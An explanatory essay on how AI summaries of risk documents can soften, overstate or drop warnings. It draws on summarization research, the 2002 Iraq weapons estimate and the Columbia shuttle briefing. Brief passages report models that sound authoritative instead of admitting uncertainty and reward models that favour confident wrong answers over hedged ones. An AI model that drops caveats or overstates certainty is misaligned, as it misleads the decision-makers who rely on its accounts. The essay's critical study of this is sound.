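# Which warnings survive when AI systems summarize risk information for decision-makers

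## What can happen to a warning in a summary

Decision-makers in government, medicine and business depend on documents about risk that they have no time to read in full, such as inspection reports, patient records and intelligence estimates. They act on summaries that other people write. AI language models now do a growing share of this work. Hospitals use them to condense patient records, and the CIA uses AI to help draft intelligence reports. Many of the source documents contain warnings. A warning is a statement that something harmful may happen, with whatever its writer adds about likelihood, severity, conditions and evidence. Warnings about tail risks, which are unlikely but very harmful events, are a particular concern because years may pass before anybody notices that a summary left one out.

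### The parts of a warning

Take an invented example. A team of engineers inspects a dam above a small town and writes forty pages about it. Most of the news is good: the embankment is stable, the drains run clear and last year's repairs have held. On page 27 the team writes:

> Overtopping, in which water runs over the crest of the dam, is unlikely (about 1 in 200 in any year), but it would flood the town. It would happen only if the spillway gate failed to open during a large flood. We have moderate confidence in the 1-in-200 estimate. One engineer on the team thinks it is too low.

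A summarizer can drop any of the six parts of the team's warning and keep the rest. The parts are the event (overtopping), its likelihood (1 in 200 a year), its severity (a flooded town), the condition (a gate fails), the team's confidence in its estimate, and one member's dissent.

Event, likelihood and severity go back to a standard definition of risk. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. They wrote the answer as a set of triplets,

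R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩},

where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage. They objected to the habit of multiplying p by x. By that arithmetic a flood that kills 200 people with a chance of 1 in 200 a year equals an accident that kills one person every year, and no town would prepare for the two in the same way. Practice is divided here. The US Bureau of Reclamation's *Semi-Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2019), a guide for dam and levee engineers, plots likelihood and consequences on separate axes, although the Bureau of Reclamation elsewhere defines risk as the product of the two. Whichever definition is right, a reader who receives only a combined label such as "medium risk" cannot work back from it to the flood.

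The condition is the part a reader can act on, since somebody can test the gate. Kaplan and Garrick described risk as hazard divided by safeguards, and they counted awareness as a safeguard, so a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. On that view, leaving a warning out of a summary increases the risk.

A confidence level describes the strength of the evidence behind a likelihood estimate, such as the team's 1 in 200 for the dam. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's definition, moderate confidence means that key additional information might shift an estimate by an order of magnitude, enough to change the decision. The team's 1 in 200 could therefore be 1 in 20 or 1 in 2,000. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which bind US intelligence analysts, forbid putting a confidence level and a likelihood in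 the same sentence because readers confuse the two. Analysts must also tell readers about significant differences of judgment, and the same principle supports keeping the dissenting engineer's view in the summary.

### Kept, softened, overstated or dropped

Suppose that the official responsible for the dam will read one sentence. Here are four candidates.

| Outcome | One-sentence summary |
|---|---|
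| Kept | If the spillway gate fails in a large flood, water could overtop the dam and flood the town; the team puts this at about 1 in 200 a year, with moderate confidence, and one engineer thinks it likelier. |
| Softened | The dam is in good condition, with a remote possibility of overtopping. |
| Overstated | The spillway gate is going to fail and the town will flood. |
| Dropped | The dam is stable, its drains run clear and last year's repairs have held. |

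The first sentence is by far the longest, and it still breaks the intelligence rule about likelihood and confidence. Keeping a warning intact takes more words, and a summarizer has limited space.

Softening means stating a warning as less likely, less severe or less urgent than the source does. A single hedge, a word or phrase that expresses doubt, can soften a warning. "Remote" in the second sentence means an annual probability below 1 in a million to an engineer who uses the Bureau of Reclamation's categories, but 1 to 5% to a US intelligence analyst. The team's figure is 0.5%, so the engineer would underestimate the danger at least 5,000-fold and the analyst would overestimate it at least twofold.

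Even the team's own word, "unlikely", is misleading when a summary leaves out the number, a 1 in 200 chance of overtopping each year. Dams have historically failed at a rate of about 1 in 10,000 a year, and the Bureau of Reclamation classes any failure probability above 1 in 1,000 as "very high". A dam may survive overtopping, but if this one would fail, 1 in 200 is fifty times the historical failure rate and means a chance of about 22% over fifty years.

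Overstatement means presenting a claim as more certain or more general than the source does. The third sentence turns a possibility into a forecast. The official may order an evacuation, or call the engineers, learn the real figure and trust the next warning less.

Language models can choose the wrong words even when they keep the content. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models explain predicted likelihoods and uncertainty in ordinary language. The models were generally consistent but miscalibrated, and they did worse on uncertainty than on likelihood. Because they had to put estimates into words, the result is relevant to whether summaries soften or overstate warnings, but the paper did not measure either problem in summaries of rare disasters.

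### The case for compression

Compression, which turns a source into a much shorter text, is defensible because the reader would often read nothing otherwise. In 2025, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the top 5% of UN reports are downloaded more than 5,500 times and one in five fewer than 1,000 times, according to NDTV's *UN Report Reveals That United Nations Reports Are Not Widely Read*. He added that downloading a report doesn't necessarily mean reading it.

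An official who stops reading the dam report after page 3 misses the warning on page 27, as does one who reads only the fourth sentence in the table. A summarizer can improve on the source by moving that warning to the top. The Bureau of Reclamation's method also compresses information. Engineers sort possible failures into rough categories because they can't always spare the time, money and data for a full quantitative analysis, and they use the categories to decide where to look harder. The fair comparison for an AI summary is therefore with whatever the reader would otherwise have read, which may be a colleague's summary or the first three pages.

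### How a language model writes a summary

Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, state the task formally. Given a document d, the model should produce

ŝ = arg maxₛ p(s | d),

the summary s to which it assigns the highest probability. In practice the model builds the text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the document, the instruction and the words so far. The software picks a token, adds it and repeats. A length limit usually enters as part of the instruction ("in fifty words"), and it alters which continuations are probable. There is no separate stage at which the program lists the facts in the document and strikes out the least important.

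The expression has no term for how much harm an error could do. A careful human editor might ask what the reader would do without each fact and how bad that could be. That editor would put the gate first and the drains near the end. A model's probabilities come from its training. According to *The Polite Liar* (2025), developers usually train the model on good examples, then build a reward model (a second program that predicts which of two answers people will prefer), and then adjust the first model to earn higher predicted rewards. People who compare two summaries of the dam report can easily mark one down for an awkward sentence, but they can mark it down for a missing paragraph only if they have read page 27.

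The severity of a danger affects a model's summary indirectly. Human writers often put warnings first, and models learn from their text. Raters may reward a prominent warning, and users can ask for the risks. *Trustworthy Summarization via Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes linking a model of risk directly to the writing process, so that a summary of medical records, for example, reflects how severe each case is.

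Many recent systems reason before they write, but in one comparison, extra internal reasoning did not reliably improve summaries and sometimes made them less consistent with the source. Yuan and Zhang tested eight prompting strategies and three reasoning models on eight datasets, including news, dialogue, novels and scientific papers. In one strategy, the model first drafts a plan that names the domain, goal, style and salient information. The models are now more than a year old, and none of the datasets consisted of risk documents.

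Salience is how strongly a summarizer, human or machine, treats a piece of content as worth keeping. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) measured it by having 13 models summarize documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words and recording which questions a reader could still answer at each length. For clinical trials, the topic of the study and the condition under treatment survived even at ten words, but the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. Three physicians each rated the statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance, while the models' behaviour corresponded to a rating of 2.5.

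The models' priorities were nearly the same across repeated runs, with a correlation of about 0.98. Their correlation with expert ratings averaged only 0.24, though the experts also disagreed among themselves, and people's ratings may not match how they would write. A model's ratings of each question's importance were also a poor guide to its own summaries. If a model leaves the gate out of the dam official's summary, running it again will probably not restore it, and asking the model about its priorities may not reveal the problem. However, the study covered ordinary technical content and did not single out severe risks.

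### True in every sentence and still incomplete

The fourth sentence in the table contains no error. Researchers who grade summaries therefore distinguish faithfulness from completeness. Faithfulness is how well the source supports what a summary states, and completeness is how much of the source's important content the summary contains. *FineSurE* (2024) checks completeness against a list of key facts from the source. *UniSumEval* (2024) measures faithfulness as the percentage of summary sentences that are factually correct, and completeness as the percentage of key facts that a reader can infer from the summary.

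Suppose the dam report has twenty key facts. Nineteen describe sound concrete, clear drains and similar findings, and the twentieth is that a failed gate could flood the town. A summary that covers only the first nineteen facts would score 100% for faithfulness and 95% for completeness. A summary with the warning and ten of the other facts would score 55% for completeness but serve the town much better. The completeness score gives every fact equal weight, so a grader who cares about the flood would have to weight facts by how much harm missing them could cause.

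The score also depends on how finely the source is divided into atomic facts, which are single claims that a grader can look for in a summary. In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), one model extracted an average of about 14 claims per article and another extracted about 22 from the same articles. A coarser list can produce a higher completeness score for the same summary, though the ranking of the summarizing models stayed stable. Coarse division is risky for a warning because, if the list records only "overtopping is possible", the softened sentence passes. Dividing the warning into six atomic facts would show that the summary had lost the number, the town, the gate, the confidence and the dissent.

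Omission, the absence of important source content from a summary, is harder to catch than a false statement. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out that a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to verify. Their method tests for a fact that somebody has already chosen, but does not cover how to choose it.

Good prose also doesn't show that a summary is faithful. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had people compare human summaries with those of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, on a five-point scale, but GPT and Claude scored higher on coherence. Stronger models have appeared since, but this combination is bad for a reader without the source, who can judge coherence but can't check informativeness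 or faithfulness.

### Why tail risks may be especially exposed

The dam warning appears once in forty pages, in hedged language, far from the headline finding that the dam is sound. Reports present many tail risks this way, and each of these features could plausibly make a warning less likely to survive in a summary.

The evidence on position is the most direct, although the effects differ in size. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that summaries matched the beginning of a source slightly better than its middle or end, with average similarity ranging from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle. *ARC* (2025) found that models summarizing long legal cases clearly favoured the start and the end. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that all the base models it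 tested lost evidence from the middle of long documents, while the reference summaries mostly drew evenly on the whole document. The studies disagree about the end of a document, but all of them found the middle at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues add that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers do, so a model may be less likely to move a buried warning to a more prominent place.

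Hedging may also make a warning less likely to survive. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers that differed only in an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure". All five preferred the direct version of a wrong answer to the hedged version, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried the hedge. The test used answers to questions, not summaries, but a model trained on such rewards may learn to drop "may" and "we estimate", which could overstate a warning as easily as remove it. A fairly simple correction inside the reward models reduced the bias.

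The evidence that models drop warnings mentioned only once is weaker, and some findings suggest otherwise. Only 26% of the trial abstracts in the salience study reported adverse effects, yet the models' summaries consistently included them. Adverse effects were uncommon across the abstracts, not necessarily within each one, but the finding is still evidence against the idea that models discard whatever is unusual.

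People have a similar weakness. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, call it consequence neglect, which means paying attention to how probable each scenario is but too little to how much it would matter. They attribute this partly to the wish to be right as often as possible. If a dam has a 1-in-200 chance of overtopping this year, an analyst who writes that it will not overtop will be right 199 times in 200. If each forecast earns the probability it gave to what actually happened, that denial scores 0.995 on average, while the honest estimate scores lower, about 0.990, because it mentions the flood. US intelligence rules discourage this by calling for alternatives, particularly "when low probability events could produce high-impact results".

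So far, it is only a hypothesis that summaries omit tail risks more often than other content. Most of the studies above tested general content or hedges, and a summarizer might keep a tail risk such as a flooded town because it is vivid. The first tests come from people who summarized warnings without language models: the drafters of the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, the engineers who briefed NASA on the space shuttle Columbia's damaged wing, and the clinicians who hand over patients at the end of every shift.

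## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and its public version

In early October 2002, about a week before Congress was due to vote on using force against Iraq, US intelligence agencies issued two accounts of Iraq's weapons. One was a classified National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment of a subject. The other was a public White Paper, and officials based its opening key judgments on those in the estimate. The estimate's key judgments have since become public, so readers can compare the two versions line by line. Most of the judgments concerned weapons that analysts thought Iraq already had or was building. Only a few resemble tail risks, so the case is mainly evidence about caveats.

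### From the estimate to the White Paper

Work on the White Paper began before work on the classified estimate. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), in May 2002 a group of officials just below Cabinet rank asked for a public paper, and a CIA analyst had an early draft by 22 May. In September, senators asked for a full classified estimate. One of them, Richard Durbin, also wanted an unclassified summary so the public could understand the issue.

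The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, who was in charge of the public White Paper, had meanwhile decided that its summary was weak. The staff replaced it with what they could publish from the estimate's key judgments. The National Intelligence Council, which produces such estimates, issued the classified text on 1 October. The Director of Central Intelligence issued the White Paper three days later.

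The Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces the classified wording, which the White House released in July 2003. The public wording comes from the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). In both, "CW" stands for chemical weapons, "BW" for biological weapons and "WMD" for weapons of mass destruction.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White Paper |
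|---|---|---|
| Chemical production | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents", probably including the same four |
| Chemical stockpile | "Although we have little specific information on Iraq's CW stockpile", Saddam Hussein probably has 100 to 500 metric tons, much of it added in the last year | "Saddam probably has stocked a few hundred metric tons of CW agents" |
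| Biological weapons | "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents", for use "potentially against the US Homeland" among other targets |
| Limits of the intelligence | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
| Drone aircraft | Probably intended to deliver biological agents; the Air Force's intelligence director disagrees | Most analysts believe it is probably intended to deliver biological agents |

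In the first pair, dropping "We assess that" presents an inference as a fact. The "probably" in the public sentence applies only to the list of chemicals, so a reader would doubt which agents Iraq was making, but not whether it was making any. Counting hedges would miss this change because each version has one.

The stockpile sentence in the White Paper's key judgments keeps "probably" but omits the admission that there was little evidence. It also omits the range, which appears later in the White Paper, so only people who stopped at the key judgments missed it.

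The public version changes the sentence about the limits of the intelligence more subtly, by describing what Iraq was doing instead of what analysts could see. In the classified estimate, analysts also admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes. The public key judgments omit that admission, and the body of the White Paper attributes the missing information to Iraq's "vigorous concealment efforts", which turns a gap in the evidence into a further reason for suspicion.

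In the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004), Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller found that the drafters of the public version had removed "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings and cut a box giving the agencies' confidence in selected judgments. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agencies' removal of the caveats had "misrepresented their judgments to the public", which could not check the classified version.

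Restoring the caveats would not have made the White Paper accurate. In the classified estimate, analysts had expressed high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons. When the committee reported in 2004, its chairman, Pat Roberts, said that the assessments were wrong and "largely unsupported by the available evidence", according to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004). The estimate summarized a large body of reporting, and much of the overstatement happened at that stage, before anyone wrote a public summary. The committee's comparison of the two texts also doesn't show how much the missing words changed readers' beliefs. The phrase "we judge" marks a claim as an inference but doesn't indicate how likely the claim is to be true.

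### What happened to the dissents

Agencies that disagreed with a judgment could put their dissent in the estimate under their own names. The most important dispute concerned tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that can enrich uranium for a bomb. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's nuclear experts, thought they probably were not. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with Energy and thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets. The bureau cited the very large quantities, the way the Iraqis had tested the tubes and how little they had done to keep the purchases secret.

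The White Paper described this disagreement as one between "most intelligence specialists" and "some". It included the minority's alternative explanation, conventional weapons, but omitted that the nuclear experts were in the minority.

The count of agencies was misleading even in the classified text, where "most agencies" included two that collect intelligence but do not analyse evidence from all sources. The four agencies that did such analysis split two to two over the tubes, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. They split three to one on the broader question of whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and only the State Department's bureau found the evidence inadequate.

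The public version left out the dissent of the Air Force, which had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones. Its intelligence director had argued in a footnote that Iraq's new drone was so small that it was probably meant mainly for reconnaissance, although it could carry chemical or biological agents. The drafters replaced the footnote with the words "most analysts". The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* points out that President Bush cited the danger of Iraqi drones in a televised speech that same month.

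A summary can therefore mention a dissent but lose most of the dissent's value if it omits the dissenter's relevant expertise. In the dam example, "one engineer thinks it likelier" would deserve much more attention if that engineer had designed the spillway gate.

### Why the drafters cut the caveats

When the committee's staff asked the national intelligence officer this question, he said the reasons were purely stylistic. In May he had advised the analyst to avoid the first person because nobody yet knew whose name the paper would be published under, so "we" might not refer to anyone. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything below it was an assessment.

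His account explains why the drafters removed "we" better than it explains why they removed expressions of doubt. The committee found a 1998 white paper on the same subject that used "we" only once but kept phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests" and "Iraq probably". The 2002 drafters also sometimes replaced "we assess" with "probably". They did so in the sentence that Saddam "probably does not yet have" nuclear weapons, and in another about chemical fillings for missile warheads. They could have done so throughout. Still, if the officer's account is accurate, a harmless rule about pronouns was enough to remove much of the uncertainty from a document about going to war.

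Officials gave a different reason for leaving out the agencies' names. They said the National Intelligence Council did not mention disagreements between agencies in unclassified papers because Iraq might learn which cover stories were believable. If Iraq knew that an American agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it could publicly make the same claim. Publishing a dissent does carry this risk, but the White Paper's reference to conventional weapons had already revealed much of that cover story.

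A committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that neither the CIA's director, George Tenet, nor the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, Stuart Cohen, knew who had inserted the words about the US homeland.

Accounts also differ on motive. The committee found no evidence that administration officials pressed analysts to change their judgments about Iraq's weapons. In *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, Prados treats the early drafting of the White Paper as part of an effort to win public support for an invasion. Whatever the motive, people who read only the White Paper were misled.

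### Which way the error ran

The committee's vice chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, said that the changes "broke all in one direction, toward a more dangerous scenario". That is nearly right, but Carnegie also lists omissions that made Iraq look less dangerous, including a judgment that it probably had genetically engineered biological agents. The public key judgments also omit the agencies' judgment that there was an even chance smallpox was part of Iraq's weapons programme. Some of these cuts may have protected secret sources.

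On balance, the White Paper overstated the danger because most of the caveats it left out were doubts about a threat. Omitting a caveat makes the claim it limited sound more certain. Cutting "as far as we can judge" from an analyst's statement that an enemy has anthrax makes the enemy look more dangerous, while cutting "as far as we could inspect it" from an engineer's statement that a dam is safe makes the dam look safer. A count of missing caveats therefore does not show whether a summary is too alarming or too reassuring.

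The warning about a biological attack on American soil shows both effects. Analysts had written that Iraq appeared, for now, to be stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States. They thought it would probably attempt them if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge, but they had low confidence in their judgment of whether it would attack. The White Paper kept only the capability and the word "potentially", and left out the condition and the confidence level.

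The condition mattered because an American invasion was the event most likely to make the regime fear for its survival. A reader of the estimate could infer that going to war might provoke the attack that the war was supposed to prevent. The White Paper left out the condition, which exaggerated the danger from Iraq and hid this danger of the policy under debate.

Officials told the committee that the public paper was supposed to cover which weapons Iraq had, not when it might use them. A second intelligence officer had considered including the judgments about use but left them out, partly because they would reveal to Saddam what analysts thought he was thinking, and partly because the agencies had low confidence in them. The second reason is worrying for tail risks in general, because evidence about rare events is usually thin, and an editor who drops low-confidence judgments will tend to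 drop warnings about such events.

One scenario in the estimate roughly fits the description of a tail risk. In what analysts called a "much less likely" case, Iraq could make enough material for a nuclear weapon by 2005 to 2007 if it got suitable tubes in 2002 and already had everything else it needed. The public key judgments give only the main forecast, which was the last half of the decade. The body of the White Paper hints at the faster route, noting that Iraq may have acquired equipment that could shorten the wait. A single scenario can't establish a pattern, and by 2002 the agencies had already disagreed about the tubes this one depended on.

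### Kent's words and the rules that followed

Intelligence officers had known for half a century that readers misunderstand words about probability. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc "a serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase, they gave odds anywhere between 20 to 80 and 80 to 20.

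Kent thought analysts had to decide how likely an event was and then find language that would "convey to the reader our exact judgment". He proposed that "probable" should mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" about 7%, give or take 5. Some of his colleagues disliked putting numbers on such judgments, and agencies did not adopt a common scale for decades.

The attacks of September 2001 and the failure over Iraq changed that. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to evaluate whether their reports properly express uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the set of analytic standards that forbids putting likelihood and confidence in one sentence, turned the requirement into rules. ODNI's *ICD 203*, named for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, obliges analysts who express a likelihood in words to choose from one of two sets of terms:

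| Probability | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |

Analysts must also note the causes of their uncertainty, including gaps in their knowledge and the age and amount of their information, and explain how these affect the judgment. Where appropriate, they should name developments that would make them more or less certain. These rules would require the sentence about having "little specific information" on the stockpile, so nobody could cut it for style. Even the classified 2002 version would fall short, because its sentence "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" contains no term for likelihood.

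The directive does not define high, moderate and low confidence, and agencies have defined them differently. Its seven probability bands also go no lower than 1%, so they don't cover the flood in the dam example, which has a 1 in 200 chance each year, or many of the disasters that matter most to governments. An analyst can give the number instead, but then the warning depends on a summarizer keeping it.

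A fixed vocabulary also protects the reader only if every later editor keeps to it. An editor who changes "unlikely" to "remote" for style moves the estimate down two bands. Language models could plausibly make such changes. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* found them weak at matching words to probabilities, although it did not test them on this directive or on editing intelligence reports.

### AI drafting at the CIA

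The CIA now plans to have AI tools do some of this drafting. In a speech on 9 April 2026, Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts "draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. He also disclosed that the agency had first used AI to generate an intelligence report in 2025. He expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

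Accounts of the CIA's first AI-generated report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) says AI wrote it without human involvement, while Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate it. Ellis said the tools would not do analysts' thinking for them, and Government Executive (2026) reported that people would stay in the process. But people did all the work on the 2002 White Paper. They were also turning key judgments into clearer prose, and the harm came from edits that an official considered non-substantive.

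Malphurs (2026), a senior CIA analyst, asked a frontier model to compare a 1960 article about computers with current debates, rewrite it with "AI" in place of "computer", and help draft an essay. *We Have Been Here Before*, published in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, reports that the model was fast and useful for comparing texts and producing early drafts. However, it was "more comfortable sounding authoritative than admitting uncertainty", and it was weakest at deciding what mattered and what to leave out. This was one writer's experience with one essay, but the same weaknesses caused the damage in the White Paper.

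*Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025) proposes replacing the traditional sequence of collecting, analysing and distributing intelligence with a system in which people and machines do all three at once. Martin, in *AI and Expertise*, describes intelligence as work that policymakers delegate because they cannot observe and interpret the world themselves. By that account, an analyst who lets a model choose the key judgments is delegating part of a task that policymakers have already delegated, which leaves them two steps away from the evidence.

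The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI could make compression less necessary. Finished reports already leave out the alternative hypotheses and doubts about sources that analysts considered. AI could help analysts record these in a searchable form, so that a reader could ask who disagreed and why. In 2002, such a record might have led a curious senator to the Air Force's footnote. It would help less if a reader had ten minutes, saw "most analysts", and did not think to ask about the others.

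Researchers have begun to test whether hedges survive when one model passes text to another, but neither Defense One nor Semafor reports any test of whether the CIA's tools preserve caveats, confidence levels and dissents. The plan to compare drafts against tradecraft standards could help if the software has access to the right documents. A checker with only the White Paper could flag "Baghdad has begun renewed production" for not stating how likely this was, but it would also need the classified estimate to detect that the Air Force had disagreed about the drone.

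## The briefing slides on the Columbia shuttle's damaged wing

The 2002 White Paper on Iraq dropped caveats, but in January 2003 engineers working for NASA kept a crucial one in their briefing on Columbia's damaged wing, on the last line of a slide. An hour later, nobody mentioned it at the meeting where managers made their decision about the damage.

The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January with a crew of seven. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, and everyone on board died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) uses e-mails, logs and recordings to trace what engineers had worked out during the flight and how much of it their managers learned. Managers thought a fatal outcome very unlikely,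 but the records contain no estimate of the probability of losing the shuttle.

### What the engineers could work out

Photo analysts noticed the strike the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of where the foam hit. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of engineers from NASA, Boeing and the contractor United Space Alliance, had until 24 January to estimate the damage. Managers wanted to know whether it was a "safety-of-flight" issue, meaning a threat to the crew or vehicle, or a "turnaround" issue, meaning repairs before the next launch.

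Tiles protected the underside of the wing from heat, and panels of reinforced carbon-carbon protected its leading edge. For the tiles, a Boeing engineer used Crater, an equation that predicts how deep a projectile will go:

p = 0.0195 (L/d)^0.45 · d · ρ₁^0.27 · (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) · ρ₂^(1/6))

Here p is the depth, and L, d and ρ₁ are the foam's length, diameter and density. V is the foam's speed at right angles to the tile, V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density.

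Engineers had checked Crater only against tests with pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, because they did not believe anything larger could hit the shuttle. The board's best estimate of the size of the foam that hit Columbia was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the largest test piece. During the flight, the team believed it might be 1,920 cubic inches, or 640 times the largest test piece. Crater usually predicted more damage than occurred within the tested range, so engineers called it "conservative", but nobody knew how accurate it was for larger pieces.

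Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tile's thickness, in which case the wing's aluminium frame might burn through during re-entry. The team discounted this result because Crater had overestimated the damage in the small tests and its equation did not account for the stronger lower layer of each tile. Both points were true, but the team had no test showing that a tile would therefore survive a piece of foam hundreds of times larger than those tested.

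The team had even less evidence about the leading edge. A similar equation, based on tests with ice, predicted penetration at angles above 15 degrees. Twelve of the team's impact scenarios had the debris hitting tile, and only one had it hitting the leading edge, at 21 degrees. But because foam is less dense than ice, the team judged that the leading-edge panels would hold and concentrated on the tiles. According to the board's findings, as listed by Spaceflight Now, the fatal breach was in the panels.

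Rodney Rocha, the team's NASA co-chair, wrote on 21 January that without better pictures the answers might range from "acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Three days later the team concluded that its limited analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue, which is a weaker claim than saying there was none.

### The slide

The engineers presented their results as PowerPoint slides. Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, analyzed the most important slide line by line, and the board printed his analysis in its report. The slide's eleven lines appear below in plainer words. Level 1 is the title, and higher numbers mark lower-ranking points.

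| Line | Level | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A review of test data "indicates conservatism" for tile penetration |
| 2 | 2 | Engineers reviewed the foam tests behind Crater, along with other data |
| 3 | 3 | Crater predicted much more penetration of the tile coating than occurred |
| 4 | 4 | Initial penetration depends on the foam's speed at right angles to the tile |
| 5 | 5 | This varies with the foam's volume and mass |
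| 6 | 4 | Soft foam needs a lot of energy to get through the hard coating |
| 7 | 5 | Tests show that it can, if it is heavy and fast enough |
| 8 | 4 | Once through, it can do significant damage |
| 9 | 5 | Beyond that point, small differences in energy can matter a great deal |
| 10 | 3 | Conditions on this flight are "significantly outside of test database" |
| 11 | 4 | The foam measured 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 in the tests |

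"Conservatism" in the title described the Crater model's behaviour in tests on small pieces, but a hurried reader could take it to mean that the wing was probably safe. Tufte, in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint*, called the title "unmerited reassurance" and suggested replacing it with "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models". Line 11 undermines the title, because if the foam was 640 times larger than anything in the tests, the tests gave little reason to think that Crater had overestimated the damage to Columbia.

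The order of the points probably did more harm than the indentation. The engineers gave the objection on line 10 the same rank as the reassurance on line 3, but readers came to it later and had to divide 1,920 by 3 to see how serious it was. The wording was also ambiguous. Tufte counted five uses of "significant" or "significantly" on the slide, with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to "an amount of damage so that everyone dies".

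The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said it was easy to see how a senior manager could read this slide without realizing that it concerned a threat to life. That is plausible, although the board did not test the slide on readers. Better writing would not have fixed a larger problem, which was that the slide was about tiles, while the damage that destroyed the shuttle was to the wing. Tufte's notes, as the board printed them, also blamed tile damage for the loss. The version in *The Cognitive Style of PowerPoint* correctly refers to the wing.

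### From forty minutes to three

At 7:00 on the morning of 24 January, the contractors' engineers presented their slides to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the flight's engineering support office. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The presenters had shortened the briefing to fit the schedule, but it still took 40 minutes. At 8:00 McCormack summarized it for the Mission Management Team, chaired by Linda Ham. He had about three minutes and did not show the slides.

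The system was supposed to work this way. After the accident, a mission manager said, according to a transcript published by SpaceRef, that "the important things that come out of those meetings" go up to the management team. Whoever passes the information up has to decide which things are important.

| Content | Engineers' briefing, 7:00 | Spoken summary, 8:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The analysis did not show a safety-of-flight issue | No safety-of-flight issue seen so far |
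| Foam far larger than in the tests | Stressed aloud, and on the slide's last line | Absent |
| Uncertainty about where the foam hit | Stressed | Part of one sentence |
| One damage scenario unfinished | Reported | One sentence |
| Leading-edge panels | Barely covered | Mentioned, with no problem expected |
| Engineers' wish for pictures | Absent | Absent |

McCormack told the managers that Crater was the engineers' "official evaluation tool", but not that the engineers had used it far outside its tested range. The slide's layout can't fully explain this omission, because the engineers had also told him this in person. The board concluded that he saw the analysis as rigorous and quantitative, and that the slide's headings and bullets "served to highlight what management already believed".

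McCormack's wording was fairly careful at first. He said that the thermal analysis "does not indicate that there is potential for a burn-through", and added that there was "a lot of uncertainty in all this". Ham restated this as "No burn through, means no catastrophic damage", and McCormack answered "Right". They were now treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety. Ham asked twice more whether the damage would only mean repairs, but nobody asked how far the managers could trust the tool.

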